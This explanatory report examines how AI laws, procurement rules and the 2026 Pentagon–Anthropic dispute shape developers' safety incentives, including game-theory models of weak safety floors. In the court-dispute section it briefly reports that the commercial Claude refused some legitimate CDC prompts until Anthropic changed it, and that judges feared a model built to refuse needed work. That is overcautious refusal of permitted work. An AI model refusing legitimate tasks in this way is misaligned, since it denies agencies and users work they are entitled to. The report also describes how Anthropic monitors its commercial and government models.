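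The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a new regulation that took effect days earlier, postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts.

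Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt from the Act's high-risk rules unless their design later changes significantly. This spares vendors from rebuilding old products, but it gives them a reason to avoid major redesigns, including ones that would make a system safer. A bank that buys an exempt system and wants the Act's protections may have to write them into its contract.

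### Colorado's narrower law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The old law would have required companies to run a risk management programme, assess their systems every year and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The new one mostly requires them to share information.

Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a seller of software for decisions about loans, jobs, housing or similar matters must tell its customers:

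- what the software is for, and which uses are known to be harmful or inappropriate
- what kinds of data trained it, as far as the seller knows
- its known limitations and risks
- how to monitor it and have a person review its decisions

The seller must also report important updates within a reasonable time, which the standard AI contracts seldom require. Both sides must keep records for three years.

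A bank that uses such software must tell applicants so in advance. If the bank turns someone down, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's part in it. The applicant can then correct wrong data and ask for a person to reconsider the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable. A bank that refuses a review as too costly needs specific evidence, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

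These duties give the bank a clear reason to question its vendor, but the law has two gaps. The bank must disclose some details, such as the software's version and data sources, only to the extent that the developer has supplied them. That is fair to a bank with an unhelpful supplier, but it weakens the bank's reason to insist on getting the information. The law also excludes chat tools that nobody markets or intends for such decisions, as long as a usage policy forbids using their output that way. A developer that doesn't market or intend its chat tool for lending can therefore stay outside the law by adding this ban to its terms, leaving the duties to a vendor that adapts its model for lending.

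Colorado also voids contract clauses that would indemnify a company for its own discriminatory use of AI (Holland & Knight, 2026). Mondaq's *Colorado Overhauls Its AI Law* (2026) adds that the developer and the user share liability for discrimination according to fault. A vendor can't make the buyer pay for the vendor's share, so it still has a reason to test its software for bias.

Colorado's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state may not be able to enforce it then because xAI has challenged it in federal court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the final rules to ask the court to block the law, and that the attorney general can't enforce it until 14 days after a ruling on that request. Colorado adopted the rules on 19 November. California's rules on automated decisions also start on 1 January, according to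 Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026).

### Laws that bypass the buyer

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers whose models took more than $10^{26}$ computing operations to train. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) notes that a business doesn't take on these duties just by buying an ordinary AI application.

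New York's RAISE Act covers disasters that a bank has little reason to pay to prevent. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model might, for example, help with a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack without human oversight.

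Large developers must publish a framework for handling such risks and follow it. They must also release information about each new model, including any outside testing. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours in some cases, and within 15 days in California.

A buyer such as a bank can read the framework and the model reports for free before it signs a contract, and compare developers without hiring its own experts. But incident reports go to the state, so a customer that also wants to be warned about incidents still has to negotiate for that.

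### Better documents or better models?

A rule can make a supplier disclose more without making its model any safer. If lending software often misjudges people with irregular incomes, its vendor could satisfy much of Colorado's disclosure duty by describing the problem accurately without fixing it.

The description may also lead a bank to buy different software or have its staff handle those applications. A vendor that has to admit the flaw to every customer may decide to fix it. Both effects depend on buyers reading the documents and caring about the problem. An accurate warning could also become evidence against a bank that ignored it.

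The right to human review affects behaviour more directly, because it makes wrong decisions cost the bank money. Suppose the bank turns down 20,000 people in Colorado each year, 5% of them ask for a review, and each review costs $80. Reviews then cost the bank $80,000 a year. If more accurate software reduced requests to 3% of refusals, the bank would save $32,000 a year, so it should be willing to pay up to that much more per year for the software. But software that wrote more convincing refusals might reduce requests just as much, so the bank should also check how often reviewers overturn a decision.

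The EU's high-risk rules include requirements for accuracy and robustness, which a vendor can't meet with paperwork alone. These requirements come closer to setting a minimum level of safety, though their effect will depend on how strict the standards are. The two economic models of minimum safety levels give different results for what happens when the minimum is low.

### How a weak rule can let the developer do less

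*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a game between two companies. The developer, called the generalist ($G$), builds a general-purpose model. A domain specialist ($D$) adapts it for a field such as medicine or banking and sells the result.

A regulator first announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for the developer's model, $\theta_G$, and another for the finished product, $\theta_D$. The developer then chooses the model's performance, $\alpha_0$, and safety, $\beta_0$. The specialist can raise these to $\alpha_1$ and $\beta_1$, but can't lower them. If either company walks away, both earn nothing. Otherwise, the developer gets a share $\delta$ of the revenue and the specialist gets the rest.

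In Laufer and colleagues' main example, each unit of performance or safety brings in one unit of revenue and each company gets half. Costs are quadratic, so doing twice as much work costs four times as much. The returns are

$$U_G = \tfrac{1}{2}(\alpha_1 + \beta_1) - \alpha_0^2 - \beta_0^2$$

$$U_D = \tfrac{1}{2}(\alpha_1 + \beta_1) - (\alpha_1 - \alpha_0)^2 - (\beta_1 - \beta_0)^2$$

Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 units of safety, because beyond that point more safety costs it more than its half of the extra revenue. The finished product has a safety level of 0.5. The formulas give these results for different floors:

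| Floors | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's return | Specialist's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.4 on the specialist | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.388 | 0.228 |
| 0.6 on the specialist | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.488 | 0.128 |
| 0.4 on the developer | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.353 | 0.450 |
| 0.5 on the developer, 1 on the specialist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.438 | 0.438 |

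A floor of 0.4 lowers the product's final safety, even though the product was already safer than that without the rule. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.4 even if the developer does no safety work. In that case, the developer still gets half the revenue from a product with a safety level of 0.4, and the specialist pays for all the safety work. Laufer and colleagues say a rule *backfires* when it lowers final safety in this way.

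Without a rule, the developer earns $0.5 \times 0.5 - 0.25^2 = 0.1875$ from safety. If it leaves all the safety work to the specialist, it earns $0.5\,\theta_D$, where $\theta_D$ is the floor on the specialist. This is more than 0.1875 when the floor is above 0.375, so the developer stops working on safety at that point. Any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 therefore makes the product less safe.

A safety floor above 0.5 raises safety, but the specialist alone does the work needed to meet it until the floor reaches 0.75. At that point the specialist earns nothing, so the developer has to help meet any stricter floor or lose the specialist as a partner.

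A safety floor on the developer alone can't backfire in this game, because the specialist adds its own 0.25. If the specialist has a floor too, a very low developer floor doesn't prevent a backfire. For example, with floors of 0.1 for the developer and 0.45 for the specialist, the developer does 0.1 and the product ends up at 0.45.

### How stricter rules can help both companies

In the last row of the table, the rule leaves both companies better off even though it only removes options. Without it, each company pays the full cost of its safety work but gets half the benefit, so both do too little.

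The developer and the specialist could promise each other to add 0.5 each, but the promise wouldn't hold without the two floors to make it enforceable. Once the developer had added 0.5, the specialist could add only 0.25 and earn 0.5 instead of 0.438. The developer would be left with 0.313, less than if it had never made the deal. Expecting this, the developer wouldn't add 0.5 either.

Laufer and colleagues solved this example for 105,651 pairs of floors, with values from 0 to 1.25 for the developer and up to 2.5 for the specialist. They found one region where rules lower safety and another where both companies earn more. Some very strict floors drive the companies out of the market.

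According to the formulas, fewer than 1% of the pairs backfire and about 3% benefit both companies. These percentages depend on the range of floors tested, so they aren't the odds that a real law will backfire. The backfires occur when the floor is slightly below what companies already do, and legislators may well choose such a floor because it attracts little opposition.

The effect also occurs with other numbers. Laufer and colleagues prove that with quadratic costs, some weak floor on the specialist backfires whenever both companies would have invested in both performance and safety without a rule, provided that work on performance or safety doesn't make the other too expensive. They also prove that floors slightly above both companies' existing levels can benefit both companies, unless performance and safety interfere with or reinforce each other too strongly.

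### Why Tsoy finds no backfire

In Tsoy's game of travel agencies and a chatbot developer, a minimum standard never reduces total safety. Tsoy says this differs from Laufer and colleagues' result because they use quadratic costs and don't model competition and bargaining directly. Comparing the two games suggests that how the developer gets paid matters most.

In Laufer and colleagues' game, the developer takes a fixed share of revenue, so it loses nothing when the specialist's costs rise. They simulated another 49,686 games in which the companies negotiated the share, and regulation still backfired in some of them. But the companies agreed on the share before either had invested. In Tsoy's paper, the developer negotiates its fee after training the model, and the fee depends on what an agency gains after paying for its own safety work. The developer therefore collects less if it leaves more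 of that work to the agencies.

This change is enough to remove the backfire from the example. Suppose the developer trains first and then bargains for a fixed fee equal to half of the specialist's gain from safety, after costs. Without a rule, the developer still adds 0.25. The specialist now adds 0.5, because it keeps all the revenue from extra safety, and the product reaches 0.75. Under a floor of 0.7, the developer still does better by adding 0.25 than by adding nothing. If it added nothing, the specialist would have to add 0.7, and the last 0.2 would cost the specialist 0.24 but bring in only 0.2, leaving less for the two to share.

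The effect of a weak legal minimum also depends on costs. In Tsoy's model, agencies pay the same for every training example and aim for a fixed total, so they already make up for whatever the developer leaves out, and a weak minimum gives the developer nothing new to exploit. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the specialist adds 0.25 however little the developer has done, unless the law makes it fill a larger gap, so the developer can use a weak minimum to leave more of the work to the specialist.

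Competition seems to matter less. It changes the agencies' target, and so how strict a rule must be to have any effect. But in Tsoy's approximation, an agency's safety spending doesn't depend on its rivals' spending.

Real deals have features of both games. A large bank negotiating a contract for an existing model can demand a lower price if the model needs a lot of extra work, as in Tsoy's game. A developer that takes a fixed percentage of an app's sales is closer to the developer in Laufer and colleagues' game.

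### What a floor does in Tsoy's game

In the first example with twenty agencies, each agency's target was 100 training examples, so requiring a total of 90 would change nothing. Requiring 120 would make each agency add 115 instead of 95, while the developer would still supply 25.

In the example where accidents cost little, the agencies did no safety work, and the developer's 18.6 examples gave them a total of 4.3. Requiring a total of 6 makes the developer do more, because the agencies must fill any gap themselves and will pay for training that reduces that work. The developer supplies 25 examples, which contribute 5 to the total, and each agency adds 1 through its own safety work.

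A regulator could get the same result at lower cost by requiring 36 examples from the developer, which are also worth 6 to each agency. The industry would pay 35 instead of 44 for work beyond the model's baseline, because one round of training serves all twenty agencies.

An upstream rule doesn't always make chatbots safer. In the first scenario, if the regulator required 100 examples from the developer, the agencies would cut their own work and the total would stay the same. The developer would lose 25 while the agencies together gained 50, so the developer would have a reason to oppose the rule even though it helped the industry as a whole.

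Tsoy also considers fines and subsidies. If higher fines raised the agencies' potential accident costs from 10,000 to 14,400, their target would rise from 100 to 120. Requiring a total of 120 would have the same effect. A subsidy should go to whoever's work determines total safety, which is the agencies when they are adding examples and the developer when they aren't. Fines and strict standards reduce profits, and an overly strict standard could make agencies give up AI or drive the developer out of the market.

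Tsoy's results on regulation assume perfect enforcement, and Laufer and colleagues treat safety as a single number that the regulator can measure. Colorado's disclosure duties don't set a required level of safety, so neither game can predict their effect on it. The games are more useful for thinking about the EU's high-risk rules, which put most of the burden on vendors and users. Laufer and colleagues' result is a reason for the EU to enforce the developers' duties as well.

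### What buyers have done so far

The clearest sign that a rule affected buyers' budgets comes from Colorado's 2024 AI law, which the state has since repealed. Under that law, a company could defend itself against the attorney general if it followed a recognised framework, such as ISO/IEC 42001, and had found and fixed its violations through testing, user feedback or internal review. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) says this defence shaped many compliance budgets. The law firm advises companies to keep the programmes they built, but acknowledges that the new law does not reward companies for having them.

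The defence would have rewarded safer behaviour as well as paperwork, since companies couldn't qualify with a certificate alone. Removing it probably gave companies that were testing only to qualify less reason to continue. Jones Walker gives no figures, so we can't tell how much companies spent or how many have stopped testing.

Others expect some of the work to continue. Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing And Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) argues that companies will still want governance frameworks to help them explain decisions to consumers and show that they took reasonable care. This is plausible for a large bank that already employs the staff, but a small employer that hadn't started the work may just be relieved to avoid it.

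Lawyers are also telling buyers to change their contracts. Mondaq's guide for employers recommends requiring developers to supply the disclosures Colorado requires. This matters to buyers because, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the October draft required suppliers to support the flow of information, but the company making the decision kept its own duties. Such advice suggests what buyers will soon ask vendors, though law firms earn money from contract reviews and don't say how many clients have acted on it.

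The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents both buyers and sellers of AI, asked Colorado to apply its rules no earlier than twelve months after publishing them. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) also suggested a grace period or phasing in the duties, starting with the most important, and complained that the state had published no estimate of the costs. Colorado kept its January date, although the court order may delay enforcement.

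Delaying a rule can reduce demand for safety even if the rule isn't repealed. If a bank planned to spend €300,000 a year checking its lending software for the AI Act, waiting 16 months would save it €400,000. A vendor that had already paid for checks its customers didn't yet need might be slower to prepare for the next deadline.

A postponed rule can still affect contracts that outlast the delay. If the bank signs a three-year contract in December 2026, the high-risk rules will apply for the last two years. Before signing, it should therefore ask for test results and the right to end the contract if the software can't comply. The fixed date makes this easier, because the vendor can't argue that the deadline depends on when the standards are ready.

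Researchers could also use the EU's delay to measure how much demand came from the law. They could collect the questionnaires that European banks sent to vendors before and after the postponement, and compare lending software with software for uses the high-risk rules don't cover. If questions about lending software fell more sharply, the deadline had probably been driving them. Counting requests for certificates and error rates separately would show whether the banks had wanted paperwork or safer software.

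## How does government purchasing change developers' incentives?

A government can ask for safer AI without passing a law by putting requirements in the contracts it signs as a customer. It may also want protections that a bank wouldn't pay for, since it answers to voters whom other people's AI might hurt. But it can also use its contracts to ask for fewer safeguards, as the US military did before its dispute with Anthropic in 2026.

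### How a public purchase can reach other customers

A government can influence a developer by buying a lot from it. Suppose a safety feature costs a developer $6 million a year, and a government contract brings in $8 million a year at a 50% profit margin. Losing the contract would cost the developer $4 million, so it would rather lose the contract than pay for the feature. If the contract were worth $80 million, the developer would stand to lose $40 million, and the government could insist on the feature. Anthropic is closer to the first case, since government contracts made up less than 1% of its revenue, according to its prospectus.

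A small customer can still change the product for everyone if a separate version would be expensive. Suppose a government version with a safety feature would cost $2 million a year to maintain, while giving the feature to all customers would cost $1 million in computing and lost sales. The developer would give it to everyone. If the feature annoyed other customers enough to cost $5 million in lost sales, the developer would offer it only in a government version.

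Anthropic already has a government version of its model, Claude Gov, which the Pentagon has used since March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's monitoring of the commercial model can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, the monitoring only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. This lighter monitoring is limited to the government version, and any stronger safeguard that a government asked for could be too.

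Companies may also copy a government's judgement of a supplier. Suppose a bank thinks 20% of developers are unsafe, and an agency blacklists 90% of the unsafe ones and 10% of the safe ones. The bank should then think a blacklisted developer has about a 69% chance of being unsafe. If the agency instead blacklists 30% of each group for political reasons, the bank learns nothing about safety and the chance stays at 20%. The bank might still avoid a blacklisted developer if it does business with the government.

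There is good evidence from the construction industry that private builders copy government purchasing standards. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, studied California cities that required their own new buildings to meet environmental standards. Private builders in those cities then adopted the leading green building standard more often, and local suppliers invested in the expertise to meet it. The AI industry may respond less, because many AI contract terms are private, while a building certificate is public and standardised.

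### What public buyers require

| Instrument | What the seller must do | Does it concern safety? | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-22 (April 2025) | Get consent before training on agencies' non-public data | Yes, data protection | Contract terms |
| US memorandum M-26-04 (December 2025) | Show that its language model is truthful and politically neutral | Truthfulness does, neutrality mostly doesn't | Agencies can end the contract |
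| US General Services Administration clause (October 2026) | Protect government data and make reasonable efforts to be accurate | Yes, mainly data protection and reliability | Contract terms and government testing |
| California's guidelines (2024) | Disclose generative AI in its products | Indirectly, by helping agencies assess risk | Review before purchase |
| EU model clauses (2025) | Manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight | Yes, including harm to the public | Binding only if the buyer puts them in the contract |

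The first two instruments come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' spending. Its memoranda bind the agencies, which must then write the requirements into their contracts. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* explains that under memorandum M-26-04, agencies should treat truthfulness and neutrality as material to payment. They should also be able to end a contract if a vendor refuses to fix a violation. A vendor that builds on another company's model may have to disclose the filters and instructions it has added. But *White House AI Action Plan* (Edwards, 2026) says agencies should avoid forcing vendors to reveal model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

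A truthful model is safer for an agency and the people it serves, since a chatbot that invents a benefits rule harms both. Neutrality is harder to classify as a safety feature. M-26-04 doesn't apply to national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to follow it there where feasible. In October 2026, the Pentagon sent its purchasing staff templates for applying the truthfulness and neutrality principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

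The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many federal agencies use. Its AI clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that GSA removed most mentions of "unbiased AI principles" after two rounds of public comment. Contractors must instead make reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty. The government can still ask for their testing methods and check models for "unsolicited ideological content". A lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she didn't know exactly what that phrase meant. Developers may not know either, and might worry that an official would treat a safety refusal as ideology.

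The June draft of the clause shows how a public contract could affect a developer that never signed it. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) found in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the draft's duties would pass down the whole supply chain, so a software vendor that sold an assistant to an agency would have to pass the relevant terms on to the model's developer. According to PubKGroup, the draft also banned training on government data and required notice of incidents within 72 hours. A developer might find it cheaper to meet such terms for all its business customers than to track which of them sell to agencies, or it might refuse to supply those that do. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, told Will that parts of the final clause could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government.

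State governments have asked for less. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analyses AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah. Boilerplate made up 77% of the provisions, while 5.3% addressed transparency, 3.0% cybersecurity, and 2.4% fairness and accountability. These shares don't measure how strong the clauses are, and one strict security clause could matter more than ten vague ones. The median contract in a separate set of more than 600 was worth only about $1 million, so few states could influence a large developer alone.

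States can combine their purchases by letting one state negotiate a contract that others adopt. Forty $1 million contracts, for example, would give the negotiator $40 million of business to bargain with. But weak terms would spread just as easily. The Federation of American Scientists recommends standard safety clauses and mandatory fact sheets about vendors' AI. California already asks sellers to disclose generative AI and has an agency's technology chief assess the risk before the agency buys. Unless the agency is willing to reject a product, disclosure gives the seller little reason to improve it.

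The EU's model clauses cover safety most directly. The full version, for high-risk systems, follows the AI Act's requirements for risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. A lighter version covers other systems. A city that uses the full version now can get by contract some of the protections that the postponed high-risk rules won't require until December 2027. But the clauses are voluntary and don't settle liability, so a city also has to negotiate what the supplier owes if it breaks them.

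### The two limits Anthropic kept

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were already looser than its commercial ones and allowed some offensive cyber operations.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its remaining restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The court order says Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's contracts for AI services include an "any lawful use" term, so the demand no longer applied only to Anthropic.

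Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to fight without human control, given how grave a mistake could be. It also thought AI enabled new kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". The limits were therefore safety features under the definition used here, and they mainly protected people who weren't parties to the contract.

The Pentagon's objection was mostly about who decides how the military could use Anthropic's AI. Its spokesman, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, said mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and the department didn't want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception. A commander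 might not have time for such a call.

The two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts or shut down a model it had delivered, so it had to trust the Pentagon to comply.

### The February orders

On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government. Judge Rita Lin, who later heard Anthropic's case in California, pointed out that these threats conflicted, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

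Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even if it had nothing to do with defence.

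The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began cutting off access within days. In early March, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the government normally reserves that label for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

Hegseth had told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised the concerns Anthropic had. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal hours after the department said it would cut ties with Anthropic. OpenAI's contracts bar the use of its technology to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions, according to the company's statement in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

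These limits sound much like Anthropic's, so it is puzzling that the Pentagon accepted them. OpenAI's limits may mostly restate what the law or Pentagon policy already forbids, which would make them compatible with "all lawful uses". In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was criticising a rival, and the full contracts aren't public, so we can't tell whether OpenAI conceded less than Anthropic had refused to concede.

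### Two courts, two results

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the two laws required separate challenges.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | The February orders and one designation | The other designation |
| Early ruling | Blocked them on March 26 | Refused on April 8 to suspend it |
| Main ruling | Found them unlawful on August 27 | Upheld it 2–1 on September 25 |
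| Position in late November | Permanent injunction | Request for a rehearing by the full court |

Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. One of her strongest pieces of evidence was a March 4 email in which Michael told the company that they were "very close" to a deal, two days after he had written a memo calling it an unacceptable threat to national security. She also ruled that Hegseth had no authority to stop defence contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, though the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

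The appeals court considered a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and decided that a supplier could be a risk without intending harm. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority said the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the department considered necessary.

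The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority relied instead on Anthropic's control over training and possible updates. The majority also cited past refusals by the model, although Anthropic had later resolved them. In one case, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic made changes.

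Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

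For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to also look for indirect uses, such as software that runs on Claude. The ruling doesn't stop other agencies from using Claude, or contractors from using it for other customers.

### The June export restrictions

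In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government later lifted the restrictions and Anthropic restored the models, but the company warned investors that something similar could happen again, Reuters reports.

The export rule was regulation rather than purchasing, although it came from the same government in the same year as the Pentagon dispute. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's contract terms and lose the business, but it couldn't refuse an export rule. The rule also affected customers with no connection to the government. A bank that lost access to Fable 5 in June had a new reason to keep a second supplier, however safe it thought Anthropic's models were.

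An export rule gives a developer a reason to invest in safety only if the developer knows which safeguards would keep its model on sale. Otherwise, it can't count on any particular safety feature to reduce the risk of another shutdown.

### Should a supplier limit lawful use?

The government's case rests on democratic control, since voters can replace a president who misuses AI but not a company's managers. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a vendor's power to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if the vendor never intends sabotage. If a dozen suppliers each set their own limits, a commander might also struggle to know which tools would work in an emergency. These are good reasons for a military to avoid a supplier whose terms it can't accept.

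Operational risk is a stronger reason for the Pentagon to replace a supplier than to punish it elsewhere. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor, which would have removed that risk. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the appeals court the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that former national security officials, including the former CIA director Leon Panetta, argued that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI.

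The developer may also know more than the buyer about when its model fails. If Claude can't reliably tell a soldier from a civilian, a limit on using it in autonomous weapons partly reflects what it can do. This argument is weaker for surveillance, where the danger is that Claude might work too well. Anthropic objected that the law on surveillance was inadequate, and the government can fairly reply that it is up to Congress to change the law. However, people under surveillance aren't party to the contract and may never find out about it, so a supplier's refusal may be one of their few protections until Congress acts.

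The government's behaviour suggests it didn't consider Claude itself very dangerous. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used Anthropic's models in operations against Iran even after the talks collapsed. By April, the White House was discussing ways to work with Anthropic on Mythos, its model for finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic evidently gained some bargaining power from its models' capabilities, but not from its safety limits.

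### Did the dispute cost Anthropic commercial customers?

Anthropic told the California court that more than 100 enterprise customers had asked about the government's actions, many of them worried about being associated with the company. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which isn't a military agency. Anthropic feared that the full ban would cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Reuters reports that Anthropic also warned in its prospectus of damage to relationships with commercial customers and partners.

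Anthropic feared losing far more than its direct government business because so many of its customers also work for the government. A bank that manages payments for an agency might have dropped Claude entirely to avoid keeping separate systems for government and other work, even if the agency spent little with Anthropic.

The available sales figures show no such collapse. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the designation, and its share of Ramp's customers rose again in October, the first full month after the appeals court's ruling.

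The full ban was in force for only four weeks before Lin blocked it, so these figures don't show that it would have been harmless. In court, the government cited Anthropic's rising valuation as a sign that the company had suffered no irreparable harm. Lin replied that the rise reflected the protection of her injunction. Anthropic's rapid growth could also have hidden a substantial loss of business among contractors. Some customers may have bought more because they admired the refusal.

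A better test would compare defence contractors with similar companies that do no government work. If the share of contractors paying for Claude rose by 2 percentage points after February while the share of other companies rose by 8, the dispute probably lowered adoption among contractors by about 6 points. Repeating the comparison after the September ruling would show whether the narrower ban had a smaller effect.

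### Which safety features public buying rewards

American government buyers have given developers good reasons to invest in security and data protection. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top secret work, and Claude also needed high-level cloud security approvals. GSA's clause gives developers another reason to protect agencies' data and make models more accurate. Like the features a bank requires, these mainly protect the buyer.

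The Pentagon has made it more expensive for a developer to limit harm to outsiders. Suppose a developer earns $50 million a year from the military and $1 billion from military contractors. If the military only switched suppliers, keeping a usage limit would cost the developer $50 million. If refusing to drop the limit also brought a 20% chance of a ban that drove away half the contractor revenue, the expected cost would triple to $150 million. A ban that covered only the contractors' military work might remove a tenth of the contractor revenue, and the same 20% chance of it would bring the expected cost to $70 million. Lin's ruling against the wider ban therefore matters more to this developer than the Pentagon's own purchases.

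The appeals court's reasoning could also affect where developers put their safeguards. The majority counted the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude as evidence of risk, which gives developers that want military customers a reason to rely less on training and more on filters that the customer controls. Other users lose nothing if a developer makes that change only in a government version, but a developer that uses one model for everyone may weaken the safeguards that stop members of the public from using it to attack a hospital.
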